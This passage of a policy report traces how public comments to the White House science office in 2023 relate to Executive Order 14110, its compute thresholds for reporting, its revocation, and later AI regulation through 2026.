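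Knowledge Ecology International dissented, warning governments against a "rush-to-regulate mode" and preferring narrow early rules that they could revise. But it wanted more outside scrutiny of software, and it identified an obstacle that the other groups had missed. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from demanding access to the source code of companies from the other two as a condition of sale. Regulators and courts can obtain code for specific investigations, but the agreement makes no such exception for the public or independent auditors. The organisation wanted the government to renegotiate or remove the clause.

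On 3 July, four days before the deadline, senior officials met union leaders in person to discuss AI. According to the White House (2023) readout, the leaders raised risks to jobs, health, privacy and civil rights, and wanted workers to develop solutions jointly with employers. The White House listed the leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America among the participants. In its docket filing, the Leadership Conference asked for collective bargaining to cover AI and for better unemployment insurance.

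### Were rights groups and safety researchers opponents?

Only some of the filings fit the common description of the two camps as rivals for the government's attention. The Leadership Conference called existential threats "speculative" and discrimination "a concrete, imminent harm". Hammond had argued roughly the reverse, that ordinary harms would matter far less if AGI were near. But Shahi and Conner asked for a way to stop runaway AGI, and Garcia and colleagues accepted that the government needed to reduce the risk of extinction even if the probability was low, though they objected to making it the only priority.

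The two camps were even closer on what the government should do. Like the GovAI researchers, EPIC and the ACLU wanted testing before and after release, including checks by outsiders. Both camps hoped to use federal purchasing as leverage. Public Knowledge and the Center for American Progress had views on a new regulator that were closer to the CNAS researchers' than to IBM's.

They would have run different tests, though. An auditor looking for discrimination compares how a system treats different groups of people, while a tester looking for dangerous capabilities checks whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. A model could easily pass one and fail the other. The Center for Democracy & Technology worried that official standards would prioritise harms that are easy to measure, such as physical and financial ones, and neglect harms to privacy and dignity.

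The Center also suggested having outside experts check the work of auditing firms that can see confidential information. This would combine the independence of academics and civil society groups, which often lack money and staff, with the expertise and access of companies and the firms they hire, which are usually not independent. Frontier developers would need a similar arrangement.

Rights groups and safety researchers differed most clearly over what should trigger a duty. Rights groups wanted the trigger to be a system's effect on someone's life. The Center for Democracy & Technology included software much simpler than modern AI, because a crude scoring formula can also keep someone from getting an apartment. Such a formula uses a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to meet the thresholds the safety researchers proposed. Those thresholds could also cover a model that nobody had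 yet used to make a decision about anyone. The government could adopt both triggers without much overlap.

The Leadership Conference hoped that tackling present harms would "help prevent tomorrow's crisis". This is partly right, since agencies that learn to audit lenders will have staff and legal powers they can use elsewhere. But that work would not teach them how to tell whether a model can evade human control.

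Better safety testing cannot answer some of the rights groups' objections. For example, Data & Society wanted to stop police from using software that is supposed to detect emotions. It doubted the software would ever work, but thought a working version would be extremely damaging to freedom of thought.

The sharpest conflict was over open models, which anyone can download. Garcia and colleagues wanted to protect them because open models spare small companies the most expensive stage of training and reduce dependence on the big cloud providers. The GovAI researchers warned that a developer cannot recall a frontier model once people have copies. A rule limited to the most capable models would not affect most open development, but it would keep smaller companies from freely building on the models they most want.

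### The argument over cost and duplication

TechNet told OSTP that new oversight should not duplicate the laws that already applied to AI. It argued that mandatory outside audits could expose trade secrets and produce inaccurate reports. It objected most to proposals to let people opt out of automated systems, saying these would raise prices, discourage investment and force companies to build a second, manual version of their services. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that rules might quickly become outdated, while voluntary guidance could keep up.

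The rights groups agreed that existing law applied, but argued that people cannot use it if they don't know what happened to them. The ACLU cited a Connecticut case in which a rejected tenant received a letter that gave a screening company's report as the reason but did not disclose its contents. Assessments and notices would supply the evidence needed to use existing law, so they would not simply duplicate it.

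On cost, EPIC replied that companies already spend money guessing what responsible development requires, and that specific federal guidance would reduce the guesswork. The Center for Democracy & Technology added that a badly designed system can lead to lawsuits and financial losses. Both points are reasonable, but neither group estimated what compliance would cost, and guidance is cheaper to follow than the mandatory testing EPIC also wanted.

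TechNet's argument about the lack of standards for auditors was stronger. The Center for Democracy & Technology also thought the auditing profession was undeveloped, but concluded that the government should help build it. EPIC proposed a federal programme to train evaluators and place them in agencies.

TechNet and the ACLU disagreed about opting out, but their positions overlapped. TechNet accepted that some uses might need a manual alternative, depending on their known risks, and the ACLU was most concerned about decisions that affect people's critical opportunities in life. Both could support a human alternative for a rejected tenant without requiring one for every website. TechNet also joined the National Urban League, Public Knowledge and the Center for American Progress in asking for a federal privacy law.

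## From the comments to Executive Order 14110

OSTP stopped accepting comments on 7 July 2023. Two weeks later the White House said it was already writing an executive order on AI, and President Biden signed it on 30 October. The administration later said the comments had informed the order but did not say which ones. Most provisions that resemble a comment also resemble something the White House had from another source.

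### From July to October

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and a thief would need in order to copy it. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to report security flaws, to develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated content, and to publish what their systems could and could not do.

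The White House announced no penalties for breaking these promises. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, a director there, called the promises a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

In the same fact sheet, the White House said that it was developing an executive order and that OMB, the White House budget office, would soon release draft guidance on how agencies use AI. Officials had therefore started on both no more than two weeks after the comment deadline, and possibly well before it. The comments could still have changed the details over the next three months, but they probably did not prompt the order itself.

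The White House also listed the people it had consulted. Biden had met AI experts in San Francisco in June, and Vice President Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. The administration had discussed the commitments with 20 foreign governments. The White House did not mention OSTP's request or the 491 comments that MeriTalk had counted a few days earlier.

### The official credit and the missing strategy

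The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. It cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the NIST framework and several earlier orders, but not the May request or the National AI Strategy.

In *Make Your Voice Heard*, a page of the government's AI website that dates from the spring of 2024, the administration later wrote that the public's comments "informed the development of the AI Executive Order and other executive actions." This is good evidence that somebody working on the order used the comments, but "informed" would be accurate even if an official had read a summary and changed nothing. The administration used the same word about two earlier requests, on a national research resource for AI, so it may be the standard phrase.

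The Biden administration does not appear to have published the strategy for which OSTP had requested the comments. By 2024 it was describing the comments as input to the order, without mentioning the strategy. The order probably took the strategy's place, since it covers most of the same subjects, but the White House never announced that it had dropped the strategy.

### Which requests match the order

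Many of the main requests have a counterpart in the order. The last column of the table lists other sources where each idea was already available.

| What commenters wanted | What Biden ordered | Where else the idea was available |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Commerce must collect them from developers | Anthropic's comment to NTIA in June |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Commerce must propose rules for foreign customers | An executive order of January 2021 |
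| Better guidance on testing | NIST must write it within 270 days | The NIST framework; the July commitments |
| A binding Blueprint for federal agencies | OMB must set minimum safeguards within 150 days | The rights groups' June letter; OMB's planned guidance |
| Stronger civil rights enforcement | The Attorney General must coordinate it | The joint statement by four federal bodies in April |
| A White House council on AI | Biden created one with 28 named members | Adam Conner's proposal in April |

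Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require the reports. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train "dual-use foundation models", how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests. The definition covers large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. OSTP had not asked directly about the last of these, loss of control, in its May request.

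This was much less than the mandatory risk assessments that GovAI's researchers had requested. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report the relevant tests they had run, but the order did not require them to run any. A company could also release a model after reporting alarming results.

The rules on cloud computing were also narrower than the researchers' proposals. GovAI and CNAS researchers wanted sellers to check anyone who bought a very large amount of computing power. Biden addressed only foreign customers, because he was using emergency powers that earlier presidents had invoked against foreign hackers. Under the planned rules, American cloud companies would report foreigners who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. The reporting rule was still a draft in spring 2024, according to *Make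 Your Voice Heard*.

Rights groups got closer to what they wanted. Biden directed OMB to require minimum safeguards whenever an agency used AI in a way that affected people's rights or safety. He listed practices from the Blueprint and the NIST framework, including public consultation, tests for discrimination, notice, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. This made some voluntary practices binding on agencies, though only "where appropriate". He exempted national security systems, which the ACLU had asked him to include.

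He also told the Labor Department to issue guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department to issue guidance on tenant screening, the subject of the ACLU's Connecticut example. He could not give such instructions to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The order's definition of "agency" excludes them, and the order only "encouraged" them to act.

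An unusual request is better evidence of influence than a popular one, because fewer people could have suggested it. The best candidate may be EPIC's proposal to add tests of AI to agencies' existing privacy assessments. In the order, Biden told OMB to ask the public how those assessments could better address privacy risks, including risks that AI makes worse. The match is quite specific, but EPIC could have made the same suggestion to officials directly, and Biden ordered another request for information rather than the change EPIC proposed.

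### How large is 10<sup>26</sup> operations?

Biden let the Commerce Department decide which models companies had to report, and told it to keep the criteria up to date. Until it did so, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 could manage in practice:

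1. Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> gives 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds of work for one chip.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips.

The CNAS researchers had estimated that a run of about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost $100 million. At the same price per operation, a run at Biden's threshold would cost about $170 million.

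The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. By the same calculation, reaching it would take 29 chips running for 100 days, which many university laboratories could afford.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. If the chip in the example runs at 40% of its maximum speed, its maximum is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so a cluster would need 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster of 29,000 chips without having to report the cluster.

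This didn't matter much for American developers, who had to report the model anyway. But the default definition for foreign customers required both a run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A foreign company using 29,000 chips for just over 100 days would meet the first condition but not the second, so its cloud provider would not have to report the run unless the Commerce Department changed the definition.

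Samuel Hammond's comment proposed the same threshold as the order, 10<sup>26</sup>. He also suggested extra criteria for biological models that are dangerous despite modest compute. The order's drafters could have chosen 10<sup>26</sup> independently, since it is the obvious round figure just above the largest models of 2023. The order does not include the CNAS researchers' more distinctive idea of multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits.

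### What Biden refused, and what he could not do

Biden did not require a licence to train or release a model, create a new AI regulator, or change who is liable when AI causes harm. All three would have needed new legislation to work as the commenters intended. A president can direct agencies and use powers that Congress has already granted, but Congress had not given any agency the power to license AI models. Congress would also have had to give a new regulator its legal authority and budget. Liability is a matter for legislatures and courts, and the order includes the usual clause that it creates no new rights enforceable in court.

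The order did not include licensing, but this is weak evidence that the White House rejected the case for it. Officials had said in July that they would pursue bipartisan legislation as well as an order. Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models, including their training and publication, if they might help people make weapons of mass destruction.

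Biden did not do everything that commenters thought he could do alone. Shahi and Conner, for instance, had wanted him to make federal contractors assess their AI tools under the NIST framework. He instead asked OMB for recommendations on applying the government's safeguards to AI that agencies buy, and for a way to bring contracts into line with its guidance. He also did not take up their proposal to work out how the president could shut down a dangerous system.

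Executive Order 14110 gave most of the work to NIST and existing agencies, as IBM and Google had recommended. The two companies did not get a policy that regulated only uses of AI, because the reporting rule applied to a powerful model regardless of its intended use. In effect, Biden adopted both of the triggers that commenters had proposed. Training compute determined when developers had to report, and effects on people determined when government uses of AI needed safeguards.

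President Biden postponed a decision on open models, the issue on which rights groups and safety researchers disagreed most, and asked for another public consultation. NTIA ran that consultation in 2024 and received 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined it alongside similar exercises in Australia and Colombia, and concluded that officials in all three countries did not appear responsive to what people had told them.

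### Other routes into the order

The July commitments explain several of the order's provisions at least as well as the comments do. The leading developers had already agreed to outside testing, protection of model weights and work on watermarks, so officials knew without the comments that these companies would tolerate such measures. Three months later, Biden ordered reports on testing and on the security of weights, and told the Commerce Department to study watermarks and other ways of labelling AI content.

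Outside experts also had more direct access. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a policy research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had played a key role in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements for powerful models. If so, the provision that most resembles the safety researchers' comments came at least partly from specialists who were already working with officials. Without the drafts, people outside the White House cannot tell whether those specialists had read the comments from GovAI and CNAS or had reached the same conclusions from the same research.

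Research on other public comments gives some idea of how much influence to expect. Most of it covers proposed rules, where influence is easier to study because researchers can compare the proposal with the final text. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) made this comparison for Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, using 70,075 comments. They broke the rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and checked which ones the agency revised.

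The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within a single set of rules, the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive, perhaps because some rules attract both more comments and more revisions. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, so a change that follows a consultation often has another cause.

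Other studies have mixed findings. The review of this research in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that agencies do respond to comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence. It also cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which would favour filings like those from GovAI and CNAS over a short statement of opinion.

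It is unclear how far these findings apply to OSTP's request. OSTP could ignore comments more easily than an agency writing a rule could. But it asked early, when officials may have been more open to new ideas than they would be when defending a finished proposal. Fan and Yao's method would not work for the order because there was no public draft to compare with the final version.

In the study closest to this subject, Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments from 40 federal dockets related to AI. Their appendix lists the search terms but not the dockets, so it doesn't show whether OSTP's request was one of them. They measured the evidence that commenters cited, and say they do not know how it affected officials. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. If companies have an unusual amount of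 influence over AI policy, it probably isn't because their comments contain more evidence. Tran and colleagues point to lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, where industry has a large advantage.

### Revocation and a second request

In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, according to Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order* (2024). Stanford HAI, a university institute that had been tracking the order's progress, recorded that President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. His administration later said in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime."

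OSTP asked the public for views again on 6 February 2025, this time through NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. NITRD (2025) sought ideas for an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. OSTP had asked in 2023 which measures would protect rights and safety, but in the new request it assumed that regulation could be the problem. NITRD published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

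The 2023 strategy never appeared, but the White House released the promised plan on 23 July 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026), about four months after comments closed. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. Individuals had written more about AI's effects on people's lives, and the plan gave those concerns less space. Again, this match does not prove that the private sector's comments shaped the plan, since the administration had favoured lighter regulation before anyone commented. The plan also recommended another request for information, about federal regulations that hinder AI.

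By December 2026, risk reporting had advanced further in the states than in federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. At the federal level, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. Its text in the Federal Register provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the government identifies these models by testing their cyber capabilities, not by training compute. A new regulator or licensing system would still need legislation from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator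 within the Commerce Department, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model, but neither is law. Civil rights groups are still asking Congress for mandatory bias testing.
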